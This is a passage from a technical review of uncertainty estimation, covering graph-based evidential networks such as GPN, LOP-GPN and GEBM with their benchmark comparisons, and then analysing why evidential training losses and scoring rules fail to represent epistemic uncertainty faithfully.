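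The weights Π(v,u) come from personalised PageRank. A walk starts at v and follows edges at random, but at each step it has a fixed probability of jumping back to v. The weight Π(v,u) is the share of time the walk spends at u in the long run. The weights for each v add up to 1, and nearby nodes usually get most of the total.

Suppose a node in a two-class problem has no feature evidence of its own, and has a weight of 0.4 on each of two neighbours and 0.2 on itself. If both neighbours have evidence (20, 0), the node receives 0.4 × 20 + 0.4 × 20 = 16 pseudo-counts for the first class, which gives Dir(17,1). If one neighbour has (20, 0) and the other (0, 20), it receives 8 for each class, which gives Dir(9,9). Total evidence is 18 in both cases, so the neighbours' disagreement affects only the aleatoric uncertainty.

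Stadler and colleagues prove that GPN satisfies their axioms. For nodes without neighbours, they use the same argument as for NatPN, so the guarantee again covers extreme inputs along one direction at a time. The result for epistemic uncertainty follows from the sum, since more evidence at a neighbour can only increase the total.

For aleatoric uncertainty, they use the fact that the spread prediction, before the prior is added, is an average of the nodes' feature-level predictions, and the entropy of an average is never below the average entropy. They also state that entropy rises whenever a neighbour's probability for the leading class falls. This holds for two classes if the same class stays in the lead. With three classes the claim needs a further condition, because a change from (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) to (0.49, 0.49, 0.02) lowers the leading probability but reduces the entropy from 1.04 to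 0.78.

In this average, each node's weight is its PageRank weight multiplied by its evidence. A node with garbled features has almost no evidence, so it barely affects the result, even when the prediction is for that node. GPN takes its spreading step from APPNP, an ordinary graph network. APPNP spreads class predictions instead of pseudo-counts, so a garbled node keeps its full PageRank weight.

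### Left-out classes, noisy features and changed edges

Stadler and colleagues compared GPN with 13 other methods on eight datasets. Five were citation or co-authorship networks, and two were networks of Amazon products that customers buy together. The eighth and largest, OGBN Arxiv, has 169,343 papers and about 2.3 million links.

For left-out classes, they removed all training labels of some classes but kept those classes' nodes in the graph as OOD data. For noisy features, they replaced one node's features at a time with either coin flips or draws from a standard normal distribution. Coin flips still look like an unusual list of which words occur in an abstract, but normal noise produces values that no such list could contain, so a format check would also catch it.

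GPN has two epistemic scores, one from the evidence spread through the graph and one from the node's own features. The table gives the AUROC of each and the best AUROC among five leading baselines.

| Test | Dataset | Best baseline | GPN, spread evidence | GPN, own features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-out classes | CoraML | 83.2 | 86.3 | 81.0 |
| Left-out classes | Amazon Photos | 88.5 | 92.0 | 76.6 |
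| Left-out classes | OGBN Arxiv | 72.4 | 74.8 | 62.2 |
| Coin-flip features | CoraML | 66.3 | 55.2 | 89.5 |
| Coin-flip features | Amazon Photos | 59.1 | 60.5 | 75.2 |
| Coin-flip features | OGBN Arxiv | 51.3 | 55.8 | 93.1 |
| Normal noise | CoraML | 71.1 | 56.5 | 100.0 |
| Normal noise | Amazon Photos | 69.0 | 61.9 | 100.0 |
| Normal noise | OGBN Arxiv | 66.4 | 55.9 | 95.5 |

Spreading the evidence helps with left-out classes because their members tend to link to each other, so a node with little evidence has neighbours with little evidence. But it also hides a single noisy node, because the node's neighbours supply the evidence it lacks. That is reasonable if the neighbours also correct the node's prediction, and they did. Under normal noise, GPN classified 81.5 per cent of the noisy CoraML nodes correctly, while none of the five baselines exceeded 21 per cent. On OGBN Arxiv the gap was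 smaller, at 65.5 per cent against 51.3.

GPN's large margins on noisy features deserve some caution. The baselines have no score based on a node's own features alone, so those tests compare a GPN score that ignores the neighbours with baseline scores that include them. When both include neighbours, GPN does worse than the best baseline in all three tests with normal noise. A user would also need to know what kind of anomaly to expect to choose between GPN's two scores.

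Stadler and colleagues also added Gaussian noise to many CoraML nodes at once. GPN's accuracy fell by less than 5 per cent with 80 per cent of the nodes perturbed, and its average confidence fell as the share of noisy nodes grew. The baselines lost more than half their accuracy with 20 per cent of the nodes perturbed, and became more confident.

Stadler and colleagues also changed a share of the edges at random. Aleatoric uncertainty rose for every model, as the third axiom requires, while GPN's average epistemic uncertainty stayed constant. They consider this reasonable because the average evidence in a node's neighbourhood does not change. It also means that, on average, GPN's total evidence does not reveal that the edges have become unreliable.

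It makes intuitive sense that GPN rated some nodes as unfamiliar. Several of the CoraML papers with the least feature evidence had an "abstract" that was only a report number and a date. After GPN spread evidence between linked papers, 78 of the 100 most uncertain papers lay outside the citation network's largest connected component.

### Is disagreement between neighbours irreducible?

GPN treats a conflict between neighbours as uncertainty that more data would not reduce. In *Linear Opinion Pooling for Uncertainty Quantification on Graphs*, Damke and Hüllermeier (2024) object that this depends on how the graph grows. In a molecule or a grid of pixels, a node has about the same number of neighbours however large the graph becomes, so a conflict can persist. In a citation network, a paper keeps gaining citations. Under homophily, most of its new neighbours will resemble it and eventually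 outweigh the conflicting one, so the uncertainty is reducible and should count as epistemic.

They argue that growing neighbourhoods are more common in node classification and cite the Barabási–Albert model of network growth. In that model, a node's expected number of links grows with the square root of the network's size, so it increases tenfold when the network grows a hundredfold.

Their alternative, LOP-GPN, keeps GPN's feature-level Dirichlets but takes a weighted average of their densities instead of adding their counts. The result is a mixture, which can have several peaks. For the node in the example above, the mixture consists of its own flat Dir(1,1) with weight 0.2 and its neighbours' Dirichlets with weight 0.4 each. These are Dir(21,1) twice if the neighbours agree, and Dir(21,1) and Dir(1,21) if they do not. Measured in nats, the two rules give:

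| Rule | Neighbours | Total | Aleatoric (average entropy) | Epistemic (mutual information) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPN | agree | 0.215 | 0.191 | 0.023 |
| GPN | disagree | 0.693 | 0.666 | 0.027 |
| LOP-GPN | agree | 0.398 | 0.233 | 0.166 |
| LOP-GPN | disagree | 0.693 | 0.233 | 0.461 |

Under LOP-GPN, the aleatoric part is the weighted average of the nodes' own aleatoric uncertainties, so conflict between neighbours does not change it, and all the extra uncertainty from conflict is epistemic. The mixture also retains the node's own epistemic uncertainty, so the epistemic part is well above zero even when the neighbours agree.

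This creates a new difficulty, because a node with no information at all, whose distribution is the flat Dir(1,1), has a mutual information of 0.193, less than half the 0.461 of the node with two well-supported but conflicting neighbours. Conflicting evidence therefore counts as greater ignorance than no evidence. When Damke and Hüllermeier discarded the most uncertain predictions first, LOP-GPN's accuracy on the rest matched or beat GPN's at almost every stage. But with mutual information as the score, accuracy fell on three of the six datasets once only the supposedly most certain nodes were left. They suspect that the higher scores for conflict than for missing evidence explain this drop.

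It may also explain why LOP-GPN is weaker on left-out classes. When uncertainty was measured by mutual information, LOP-GPN detected these classes less well than standard GPN on all six datasets. On CoraML it scored 45.2, which is below chance, while GPN scored 86.2. LOP-GPN's aleatoric uncertainty scored 88.5 on the same dataset, so the information needed to detect the left-out classes was in its aleatoric measure rather than its epistemic one.

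LOP-GPN did better than GPN on noisy features, but GPN's results in that comparison were surprisingly poor. Under normally distributed noise on CoraML, Damke and Hüllermeier report an accuracy of 81.7 per cent for LOP-GPN and 17.9 for GPN. Stadler and colleagues had reported 81.5 per cent for GPN on the noisy nodes themselves. The procedures may differ, since Stadler and colleagues perturbed one node at a time in that test, but GPN also remained accurate when they perturbed most nodes. GPN also did worse in the later paper without any noise. On OGBN Arxiv with left-out classes, its accuracy on familiar classes was 73.8 per cent in the original paper and 55.4 in the later one, although Damke and Hüllermeier built on the original code and used the same settings. Some of LOP-GPN's advantage may therefore come from GPN runs that went badly.

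Averaging densities also takes more computation. GPN can spread its counts in a few passes over the edges without computing Π in full. LOP-GPN needs the individual weights in Π, one for each pair of nodes, and OGBN Arxiv has about 29 billion pairs. Damke and Hüllermeier therefore reassign small weights to the node itself on the four larger datasets. The entropy of a mixture has no closed form, so they train with an upper bound on the loss.

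### Learning how to combine neighbours

It is hard to know in advance whether conflicts in a graph will resolve, and the answer may differ between parts of the graph. In *CUQ-GNN* (Damke and Hüllermeier, 2024), the same pair let the network learn how to combine neighbours. A graph neural network first mixes each node's features with those of its neighbours, and a Posterior Network then computes evidence from the mixed representation. A conflict can produce low evidence, an even prediction with high evidence, or a confident prediction, depending on what fits the training data.

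However, none of GPN's guarantees carry over. There is also no score for a node's own features, because the mixing happens before the densities are computed.

Damke and Hüllermeier tested three versions, each with a different graph network. The version with PageRank-style mixing, CUQ-PPR, was most often the best detector of normal noise. Using total evidence to detect the noise, it scored 91.2 on CoraML, compared with 70.6 for GPN and 60.2 for LOP-GPN. But it classified only 26.9 per cent of the nodes correctly, compared with 81.7 per cent for LOP-GPN, so LOP-GPN is the better choice if the aim is to classify nodes despite the noise rather than to find the noisy ones.

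GPN most often scored best on left-out classes. On Amazon Computers, mutual information from CUQ-PPR scored 50.7, no better than guessing. With clean data, however, the CUQ models were either about as accurate as GPN or much more accurate. Their accuracy also approached 100 per cent as they discarded more of their uncertain predictions, while GPN's did not.

The 2026 *probly* paper by Hofman and colleagues includes a small comparison of GPN and LOP-GPN on a synthetic graph. LOP-GPN's epistemic uncertainty was high near the boundaries between clusters, where all its misclassified nodes lay. GPN spread its uncertainty more evenly, with high values across most of one cluster. Hofman and colleagues conclude that GPN's scores are less useful for deciding which predictions to discard, and they interpret the boundaries as regions with little data. But neighbouring nodes also disagree most at boundaries,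 and LOP-GPN counts disagreement as epistemic uncertainty by design, so the high values can't be attributed to missing data from this example alone. Damke is also one of the paper's lead authors, and the paper reports no scores for this example.

### Combining several scales with energy

GPN leaves users to choose between a score that includes neighbours and one that ignores them. Three researchers at the Technical University of Munich, Fuchsgruber, Wollschläger and Günnemann (2024), in *Energy-based Epistemic Uncertainty for Graph Neural Networks*, combine scores at different scales into one. Their method, GEBM, works on an ordinary graph network that has already been trained. It starts from the energy of a node, which for logits z₁, …, z_K is

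E = −ln Σₖ exp(zₖ).

Large logits give low energy, which GEBM treats as a sign of familiarity. It computes three versions of the energy. Independent energy uses only the node's own features. Local energy averages the logits over the neighbourhood, then applies the formula. Group energy applies the formula to each node, then averages the results.

Averaging logits before computing energy gives a different result from averaging energies when neighbours conflict. Suppose a node has logits (5, 0), its only neighbour has (0, 5), and both have equal weight. Each has an energy of −5.01, so the group energy is also −5.01. The averaged logits are (2.5, 2.5), which give a local energy of −3.19. If the neighbour had agreed, the node's own, group and local energies would all have been −5.01. Disagreement therefore counts as epistemic uncertainty in local energy, much as it does in LOP-GPN, but doesn't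 affect group energy, just as it doesn't affect GPN's total evidence. GEBM combines the three energies with a soft maximum, so a high value at any scale raises the score. In this example, disagreement raises the score from −3.91 to −2.91.

Logits can keep growing far from the training data, so Fuchsgruber and colleagues add a term, based on Gaussians fitted to the training nodes, that raises the energy in those regions. They prove that the corresponding density then has a finite integral, as a normalizing flow's density does. GEBM can therefore also replace GPN's flows as the source of pseudo-counts.

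Their tests were stricter than GPN's originals in one respect. They removed the OOD nodes and their edges from the graph during training, whereas earlier tests had left them in place. They also added structural shifts, such as training only on nodes whose neighbours mostly share their class and then testing on the rest. The table gives AUROC for the epistemic scores:

| Shift | CoraML, GPN | CoraML, GEBM | Amazon Photos, GPN | Amazon Photos, GEBM |
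|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-out classes | 88.1 | 91.6 | 87.3 | 83.6 |
| Coin-flip features | 52.4 | 94.5 | 54.9 | 64.2 |
| Normal noise | 55.5 | 86.4 | 55.5 | 92.4 |
| Neighbours from other classes | 51.5 | 76.7 | 47.0 | 68.3 |

GEBM had the best average rank among epistemic scores on all eight datasets, between 2.5 and 3.8, while GPN's was between 5.3 and 7.2. GPN's figures for noisy features are close to those of its spread evidence in the original paper, so the comparison seems to leave out the score based on a node's own features, which had detected such noise almost perfectly. GEBM's advantage is that users don't have to pick the right score beforehand. It was less sensitive to one of the seven shifts, where the OOD nodes were those with low PageRank, and like GPN, it assumes homophily.

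### Wider comparisons, 2025–2026

Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evidential Uncertainty Probes for Graph Neural Networks*, compared 14 models on eight datasets. They defined five sets of left-out classes per dataset, because earlier papers had each chosen their own. GPN's overall average rank was 6.0 out of 14, ahead of an ensemble at 8.4. Its rank ranged from 1.4 on Amazon Computers to 11.0 on the citation network CiteSeer.

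Their results also suggest that spreading uncertainty along edges matters more for this task than how a model computes that uncertainty. A graph network that outputs evidence without estimating a density ranked 9.5. When Yu and colleagues spread its vacuity to neighbouring nodes, it ranked 4.9, better than GPN's 6.0. GNNSafe, which spreads the energy of an ordinary classifier, also ranked 6.0.

Their own model, EPN-reg, had the best average rank, 3.8. It trains a small network, with two extra penalties, to predict total evidence from the internal features of an already trained classifier. Without the penalties, it tended to assign high evidence to both familiar and unfamiliar nodes, and its average rank was 9.2. They tuned the penalty weights on one of the OOD settings but used hyperparameters recommended in earlier papers for the competing models, which gives EPN-reg some advantage.

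All these tests measure whether unfamiliar nodes score higher than familiar ones. Meneghini, Ferrini and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Epistemic Uncertainty in Node Classification through Information Growth*, tested whether epistemic uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate, as its definition requires. This is harder to test on graphs than on photographs, because a larger graph need not be a larger sample of the same process. They therefore used random graph models in which any part of a large graph has the same distribution as a whole graph of that part's size. They drew 20 sequences of graphs from each of two such models, with the graphs growing from 500 to 10,000 nodes, and retrained every method at six sizes.

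The average epistemic uncertainty of GPN, LOP-GPN and the CUQ models stayed roughly constant. Meneghini and colleagues also prove that this uncertainty cannot fall to zero. With unlimited data and a perfectly flexible network, the training loss leads to a total evidence of K + 1/λ, where λ is the weight of the entropy regulariser. This total is for a node after spreading in GPN, and for each feature-level Dirichlet before pooling in LOP-GPN. The formula does not include the amount of training data, as in Carlotti and colleagues' proof.

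The result bears on the dispute about conflict. In these random graphs, a node's neighbourhood grows in proportion to the graph, which is the situation Damke and Hüllermeier designed LOP-GPN for. Its uncertainty about a node should therefore fall as neighbours accumulate, but it did not. LOP-GPN counts disagreement as epistemic uncertainty without making that uncertainty reducible.

Meneghini and colleagues propose an ensemble of 100 ordinary graph networks instead. They estimate how likely each pair of nodes is to be linked, draw 25 new graphs from those estimates, and train four networks on each. On one of the two graph models, the ensemble's epistemic uncertainty fell by 61 to 94 per cent as the graph grew from 500 to 10,000 nodes, depending on the type of network. A standard ensemble of ten networks, trained on the original graph from different random starts, showed no consistent decline.

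To estimate the links, the new ensemble has to find similar nodes. In these experiments it used the hidden positions from which the graphs had been generated, which would not be available in a real application. It also redraws only the edges and keeps the same labels and features, so it covers only part of what a fresh sample would change. Meneghini and colleagues have not proved that its uncertainty vanishes in the limit, and on the second graph model the decline was weaker and uneven for one type of network.

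## Why a training loss cannot reward honest ignorance, 2022–2023

Evidential networks, like ordinary classifiers, learn from labels by minimising a loss. For ordinary classifiers, a mathematical guarantee explains why this works for learning probabilities. In *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) asked whether the losses of evidential networks have a similar guarantee. They concluded that these losses push a network to state more or less confidence than its data justify.

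### Proper scoring rules

A loss is a proper scoring rule if a forecaster gets the lowest expected loss by stating the true probability. It is strictly proper if every other statement does worse. Suppose a coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time and the forecaster pays the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. Stating a probability q for heads then costs, on average,

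−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q).

The expected loss is 0.632 at q = 0.6, 0.611 at q = 0.7 and 0.639 at q = 0.8, and its minimum is exactly at 0.7. A forecaster who never sees the true probability can therefore find it by adjusting q until the average loss over many tosses stops falling. *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) gives the log loss and the Brier score as standard examples of proper scoring rules.

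Some plausible losses reward exaggeration. Suppose a coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time, and the loss is 1 minus the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome. Stating the true probability of heads, 0.7, gives an average loss of 0.42, while stating 1 gives only 0.30. Bengs and colleagues found that the losses of evidential networks similarly reward a network for exaggerating its certainty about the probabilities it predicts.

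### What a second-order loss should achieve

We can estimate a coin's true probability of heads from its tosses. A second-order distribution describes a belief about that probability, and estimating it the same way would require a sample of probabilities drawn from it. No such sample can exist, because the coin has only one true probability, and the data contain no correct belief to compare the distribution with.

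Bengs and colleagues therefore call a loss "appropriate" if the prediction that minimises it on a series of tosses meets two minimal requirements. The prediction's expected uncertainty must never rise as the number of tosses grows, and must fall at some point. With unlimited tosses, the prediction must converge on complete certainty about the true probability.

The analysis uses a single coin because it is the simplest case. A network has to pool the labels of similar inputs, and within each group the problem resembles repeated tosses of one coin.

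### The outer loss favours total certainty

An outer loss in effect scores a forecaster who states a probability drawn at random from the second-order distribution. Under log loss, this never does better than stating the distribution's average. Suppose the forecaster is equally likely to state 0.6 or 0.8 as the probability that a coin lands heads. The average loss is 0.367 if it lands heads and 1.263 if it lands tails. Stating the average, 0.7, gives lower losses of 0.357 and 1.204.

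The proof generalises this example. Log loss and the Brier score are convex, so the loss at an average is never higher than the average of the losses (Jensen's inequality). Replacing any second-order distribution with complete certainty at its mean therefore never raises the loss on any toss. This means that a point mass, a distribution with all its weight on one value, can always achieve the minimum loss. The best point mass is at the observed frequency of heads, whether there have been ten tosses or ten million. Second-order uncertainty is therefore zero from the start and cannot fall as data accumulates.

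The table gives the expected losses for the 70/30 coin. Beta(a, b) is the two-class Dirichlet, where a is the pseudo-count for heads and b is the pseudo-count for tails. The inner loss scores only the mean prediction.

| Prediction | Total evidence | Outer log loss | Inner log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.7, 0.3) | 1 | 1.328 | 0.611 |
| Beta(7, 3) | 10 | 0.664 | 0.611 |
| Beta(70, 30) | 100 | 0.616 | 0.611 |
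| Certainty at 0.7 | unlimited | 0.611 | 0.611 |

Someone who has seen seven heads in ten tosses has good reason to be unsure of the true probability, and Beta(7,3) reasonably describes that uncertainty. But the average outer loss on those ten tosses is 0.664 for Beta(7,3) and 0.611 for certainty that the probability is 0.7. These averages are the same for 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, because they depend only on the proportion of heads. When the total evidence α₀ is large, a spread-out belief adds about 1/(2α₀) to the loss, so the loss keeps falling as α₀ rises.

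The squared-error loss that Sensoy and colleagues use has the same tendency. Its second term is the variance of the Dirichlet, which reaches zero only when the evidence is infinite or the mean gives one class a probability of 1.

A concave loss would be worse. Bengs and colleagues show that after seven heads and three tails, the best prediction under such a loss is complete certainty that the coin always lands heads, even though the three tails rule that out.

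*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) extended the result from one coin to flexible networks that predict classes, quantities or counts. The team trained small two-class networks 40 times on the same 1,000 examples, using the outer log loss with no regulariser. The networks' evidence was still growing after 15,000 passes through the data, so how certain such a network appears depends in practice on how long it is trained.

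### The inner loss leaves the evidence open

Under the inner loss, all four predictions in the table score 0.611, so no number of tosses can distinguish between them. Jürgens and colleagues prove this for Dirichlet outputs in general, and in their experiment the evidence varied widely between runs on the same data. Meinert and colleagues found the same problem in deep evidential regression, which also uses an inner loss and leaves the split undetermined.

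A small entropy regulariser breaks the tie by selecting the flattest distribution with the right mean. For the 70/30 coin, this is about Beta(1.97, 0.84), whether the frequency comes from ten tosses or a million.

Counts are different because each gamma distribution over the rate of a Poisson gives a different forecast, so the inner loss has a unique best answer. But that forecast is a negative binomial, which allows more scatter than a Poisson, and minimizing the loss selects the negative binomial that best fits the observed counts. The width of the gamma then reflects scatter in the outcomes, which would remain no matter how much data the model had.

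### The role of λ

Most evidential losses for classification avoid total certainty with the entropy regulariser, weighted by λ. Bengs and colleagues trace its appeal to Bayes' rule. For log loss, the Bayesian posterior is the distribution that minimises

(sum of the outer losses over all tosses) + KL(distribution‖prior).

With a flat prior, the KL term equals the negative entropy up to a constant, so the evidential loss resembles Bayesian inference. But it adds the KL term once for every training example instead of once for the whole dataset. The pull towards the prior therefore grows as fast as the data, and the data never outweigh it. For seven heads in ten tosses, Bayesian inference gives Beta(8, 4), and for 700,000 heads in a million tosses it gives Beta(700,001, 300,001). The evidential loss with λ = 1 gives Beta(1.7, 1.3) in both cases.

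For a coin, setting λ to 1 divided by the number of tosses would restore the Bayesian answer exactly. Bengs and colleagues consider shrinking λ as the data grow, but object that something outside the loss would then control the uncertainty. For a classifier, setting λ this way would also require knowing how many training examples bear on a particular input, which is what the evidence is supposed to estimate.

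They also argue that the regulariser makes uncertainty depend on how predictable the outcome is. A flat distribution has an expected outer log loss of 1 for any coin. Becoming certain of the true probability reduces the loss to 0.693 for a fair coin, but to 0.056 for a coin that lands heads 99 per cent of the time. The regulariser penalises concentration similarly in both cases, but concentration reduces the loss much less for the fair coin, so a flat prediction may mean only that a sharper one would improve the loss little. This effect appears when entropy is the measure of uncertainty, but not when total evidence is, because the optimal total evidence under log loss is the same for every coin.

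They proved that setting λ too large prevents convergence on the truth and setting it too small leads to total certainty. They allowed that there might be a range in between where neither result applied.

### The correction to the proofs

Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, found an error in the proofs of both results about λ. The proofs set the entropy of a point mass to 0, when it should be minus infinity.

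A uniform density on an interval of width w has differential entropy ln w. On the range from 0 to 1, the flat distribution has the highest possible entropy, 0. The entropy is −4.6 for a width of 0.01 and −13.8 for a width of one millionth, and it falls without limit as the interval shrinks to a point. Total certainty therefore has an entropy of −∞, which the regulariser penalises infinitely for any positive λ. Wrongly setting that entropy to 0 makes the regulariser treat total certainty as favourably as total ignorance.

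Of the three main theorems in the 2022 paper, the one about the unregularised outer loss still holds, since it does not involve entropy. The claim that a small λ leads to total certainty is false. Shen and colleagues strengthen the claim that a large λ prevents convergence by showing that some uncertainty remains for every positive λ, even with unlimited data. The corrected results still show that no fixed λ meets both requirements, because uncertainty is absent from the start when λ is zero and never disappears when λ is positive.

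The false claim that the loss rewards complete certainty is nearly right in practice. With the Posterior Network's λ of 10⁻⁵ and a network free to output any evidence, the prediction that minimizes the loss after seven heads in ten tosses is about Beta(70,001, 30,001). Its standard deviation is 0.0014, compared with 0.13 for the Bayesian Beta(8,4), so the network would be far more certain than ten tosses justify.

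The simulation in the 2022 paper also supports the theorems less than it first appears to. Bengs and colleagues computed the best-fitting distributions for 10 to 100,000 tosses of a fair coin, using the Brier score. With λ = 1, the entropy of these distributions, measured over 1,000 bins, fell from 9.6 bits to 3.2. Beyond the first hundred tosses, it fell by about 1.7 bits for each tenfold increase in data, as it would for a Bayesian posterior. These figures are consistent with a regulariser that counts once for the whole dataset. Under the loss in the theorems, the uncertainty would have stayed roughly constant, so the simulation does not illustrate that loss.

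Some later work accepts the theory but still uses the methods. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which estimates the relevance of search results from users' clicks, acknowledges that its loss does not produce a distribution of the right shape. It uses the entropy regulariser and early stopping to keep the distribution from collapsing to a point, and treats the result as a useful proxy. *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026) cites the 2022 paper as a reason to replace second-order probabilities with possibility theory, another way to represent incomplete knowledge.

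### Second-order scoring rules

The 2022 results covered only the losses already in use, so a better loss might have existed. In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman tried to rule this out by extending proper scoring rules.

Let Q be a forecaster's actual belief about the true probability, R the second-order distribution that the forecaster reports, and L(R, y) any loss that compares the report with one outcome. By the forecaster's own lights, the expected loss is

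S(R, Q) = average of L(R, y), with p drawn from Q and then y drawn from p.

The loss is proper if reporting R = Q is always among the best choices, and strictly proper if it is always the only best choice.

A loss is strictly proper if reporting one's true belief is the only way to minimise expected loss. No loss, whatever its form, can be strictly proper for beliefs about a coin's probability of heads if it uses only the report and the outcome of one toss. Suppose Anna is certain that this probability is 0.7, while Ben's belief is Beta(7,3). Both therefore give heads a probability of 0.7 on the next toss, so any given report has the same expected loss for both. If certainty at 0.7 is the only best report for Anna, it is also the only best report for Ben, who would have to misstate his belief to minimise his expected loss.

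A loss can still be proper in the weaker sense. Under the inner log loss, for example, Ben's honest report ties with every other report that has a mean of 0.7, so training does not favor it over the others.

Bengs and colleagues go further, claiming in a theorem for classification that a loss cannot be proper even in the weaker sense if it meets either of two conditions. The first condition is that the loss varies almost continuously and is lower exactly when the report gives the observed class a higher mean probability. This half of the theorem is too strong, because for two classes the squared error of the mean meets the condition, yet an honest report is always among the best. The second condition is that the loss sometimes favours a report with a lower mean probability for the observed class, with a further restriction on how it treats the remaining classes. Bengs and colleagues intend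 this condition to cover regularised losses that pull predictions towards the flat distribution. They give a similar theorem for regression and apply it to the loss of Amini and colleagues.

They acknowledge that the conditions do not cover every possible loss, and conclude only that there "seems" to be no suitable one. The argument about Anna and Ben does cover every possible loss, and it shows that a loss computed from single outcomes cannot make honesty about uncertainty the uniquely best policy.

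They attribute the problem to training, which judges a distribution over probabilities by a single outcome, when the natural comparison would be with observed probabilities. They conclude that learning such a distribution must be Bayesian, and that the prior this requires will influence how much uncertainty the model reports.

### Testing with single labels

The same limit affects attempts to check second-order predictions after training. *Can we trust our models?* (Hoarau, 2026) calls a two-class model epistemically calibrated if, among inputs that receive the same second-order distribution, the frequency of the positive class equals that distribution's mean. This is stricter than ordinary calibration because it separates inputs whose distributions have the same mean but different spreads. Suppose a model gives half its inputs Beta(7,3) and half Beta(70,30), and the true frequencies of the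 positive class are 0.6 and 0.8. The model is calibrated overall at 0.7 but fails Hoarau's test.

Hoarau proves that if a model passes the test, the spread gives no information about the label beyond what the mean gives, so the test can't check the size of the spread. If both frequencies were 0.7, the model would pass, and it would still pass if it swapped the two distributions or made both a hundred times more concentrated.

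According to *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), researchers have no broadly accepted way to evaluate second-order predictions. The paper covers only ordinary probabilities, partly because the action with the highest expected utility depends only on the averaged prediction. Anna and Ben should therefore accept the same bets on the next toss. Their beliefs lead to different choices only when they have a further option, such as paying to see more tosses before betting.

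### Changing what the loss compares

Shen and colleagues object that the 2023 result applies only to losses based on single outcomes. In distillation, a network instead learns to imitate the varied predictions of an ensemble. Each member's prediction is a probability vector, so the network learns from samples of a distribution over probability vectors, which ordinary labels don't provide. A KL divergence can then reward the network for matching that whole distribution, and its uncertainty can be as good as the ensemble's.

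They make the same objection to defend standard evidential losses, which can also be written as KL divergences. The objection is less convincing there because the target in those divergences is a Dirichlet built from one label and a fixed λ. The loss still compares a report with a single outcome, so the argument about Anna and Ben applies.

Another solution is to collect more than one label per example. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) considers a model that predicts from X-rays whether a bone needs a cast. The model returns 50 per cent for a large group of scans it cannot tell apart. Either every scan in the group is ambiguous, or half clearly need a cast and half clearly do not. One label per scan gives an even mix of yes and no in both cases. If two doctors label each scan independently, ambiguous scans produce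 all four combinations of answers equally often, whereas the doctors always agree on clear ones.

The second label shows the variance of the true probabilities within the group. With "cast" coded as 1 and "no cast" as 0, the product of the two labels averages 0.25 for the ambiguous scans and 0.5 for the clear ones. Subtracting the squared mean, 0.25, gives variances of 0 and 0.25. More labels per scan show more of the distribution's shape, and Ahdritz and colleagues prove that with k labels per scan the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/√k.

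In *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration*, Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026) use pairs of labels to measure and correct the mean and variance predicted by an existing two-class model. They first add a little random noise to the model's outputs, which smooths the relationship they need to estimate. With n pairs, the error of their estimate then falls roughly as 1/√n, and they prove that no method can do much better. The correction works on any such model, including an evidential one.

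These methods define epistemic uncertainty as the variation in true probabilities among inputs that the model treats alike. A single coin has no such variation, so they would assign complete certainty to a heads probability of 0.7 even after only ten tosses. If we took many coins and grouped those that landed heads seven times in ten, the distribution of their true probabilities would be exactly the Bayesian posterior with the actual mix of coins as the prior. These methods therefore still rely on the prior that Bengs and colleagues consider necessary, but it comes from the population of coins.

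Repeated labels are available when several experts can judge the same image, or when a large model labels data for a smaller one. Ahdritz and colleagues note that such labels are not available for outcomes that happen only once, such as whether a particular patient recovers.

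## What evidential networks learn instead, 2024

Bengs and colleagues had shown that no loss computed from single labels can make a faithful statement of uncertainty the uniquely best output. In 2024, Shen and colleagues worked out which output is best for most evidential classifiers, a question the earlier work had not answered in general. At the minimum of the loss, the network predicts the true class probabilities, pulled slightly towards the flat prior. The amount of evidence it assigns to them depends only on the number of classes and the regulariser's weight λ.

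### A target that ignores the amount of data

The derivation takes a few lines. Consider one input whose true class probabilities are η = (η₁, …, η_K). Let q be the density of the network's Dirichlet, and let E denote an average over probability vectors p drawn from it. Averaged over the labels that such an input can have, the Posterior Network's loss is

average loss = E[−Σₖ ηₖ ln pₖ] − λH(q).

The differential entropy H(q) equals −E[ln q(p)]. Substituting this and taking λ outside gives

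average loss = λ × E[ln q(p) − ln(p₁^(η₁/λ) × … × p_K^(η_K/λ))].

The product in the last term is a Dirichlet density with parameters 1 + ηₖ/λ, apart from its normalising constant. The expectation is therefore a KL divergence plus a constant:

average loss = λ × KL(q ‖ Dir(1 + η/λ)) + constant.

The constant does not depend on the network's output, and the divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The best possible output is therefore Dir(1 + η/λ).

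For η = (0.7, 0.3) and λ = 0.01, the target is Beta(71, 31). The number of training examples appears nowhere in the formula, so the target is the same whether the network saw a hundred examples or ten million. In effect, the loss credits every input with 1/λ = 100 labels. The table compares this with the Bayesian posterior under a flat prior, for an input whose labels split exactly 70/30:

| Labels seen | Bayesian posterior | Its standard deviation | Evidential target | Its standard deviation |
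|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Beta(8, 4) | 0.131 | Beta(71, 31) | 0.045 |
| 100 | Beta(71, 31) | 0.045 | Beta(71, 31) | 0.045 |
| 10,000 | Beta(7,001, 3,001) | 0.0046 | Beta(71, 31) | 0.045 |
| 10,000,000 | Beta(7,000,001, 3,000,001) | 0.00014 | Beta(71, 31) | 0.045 |

The two agree at 100 labels. With fewer, the evidential target is too confident, and with more it is too cautious.

The target's total evidence also does not vary within a dataset. It is K + 1/λ at every input, so a region with three training examples has the same total as one with three thousand. Meneghini and colleagues later derived the same total for graph models.

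Shen and colleagues extend the theorem to quantities and counts. If the true average count is 5 and the target distribution is a Poisson, the same steps with an entropy regulariser and λ = 0.01 give Gamma(501, 100). Its mean is 5.01 and its standard deviation is 0.22, again regardless of the amount of data.

### Which losses the theorem covers

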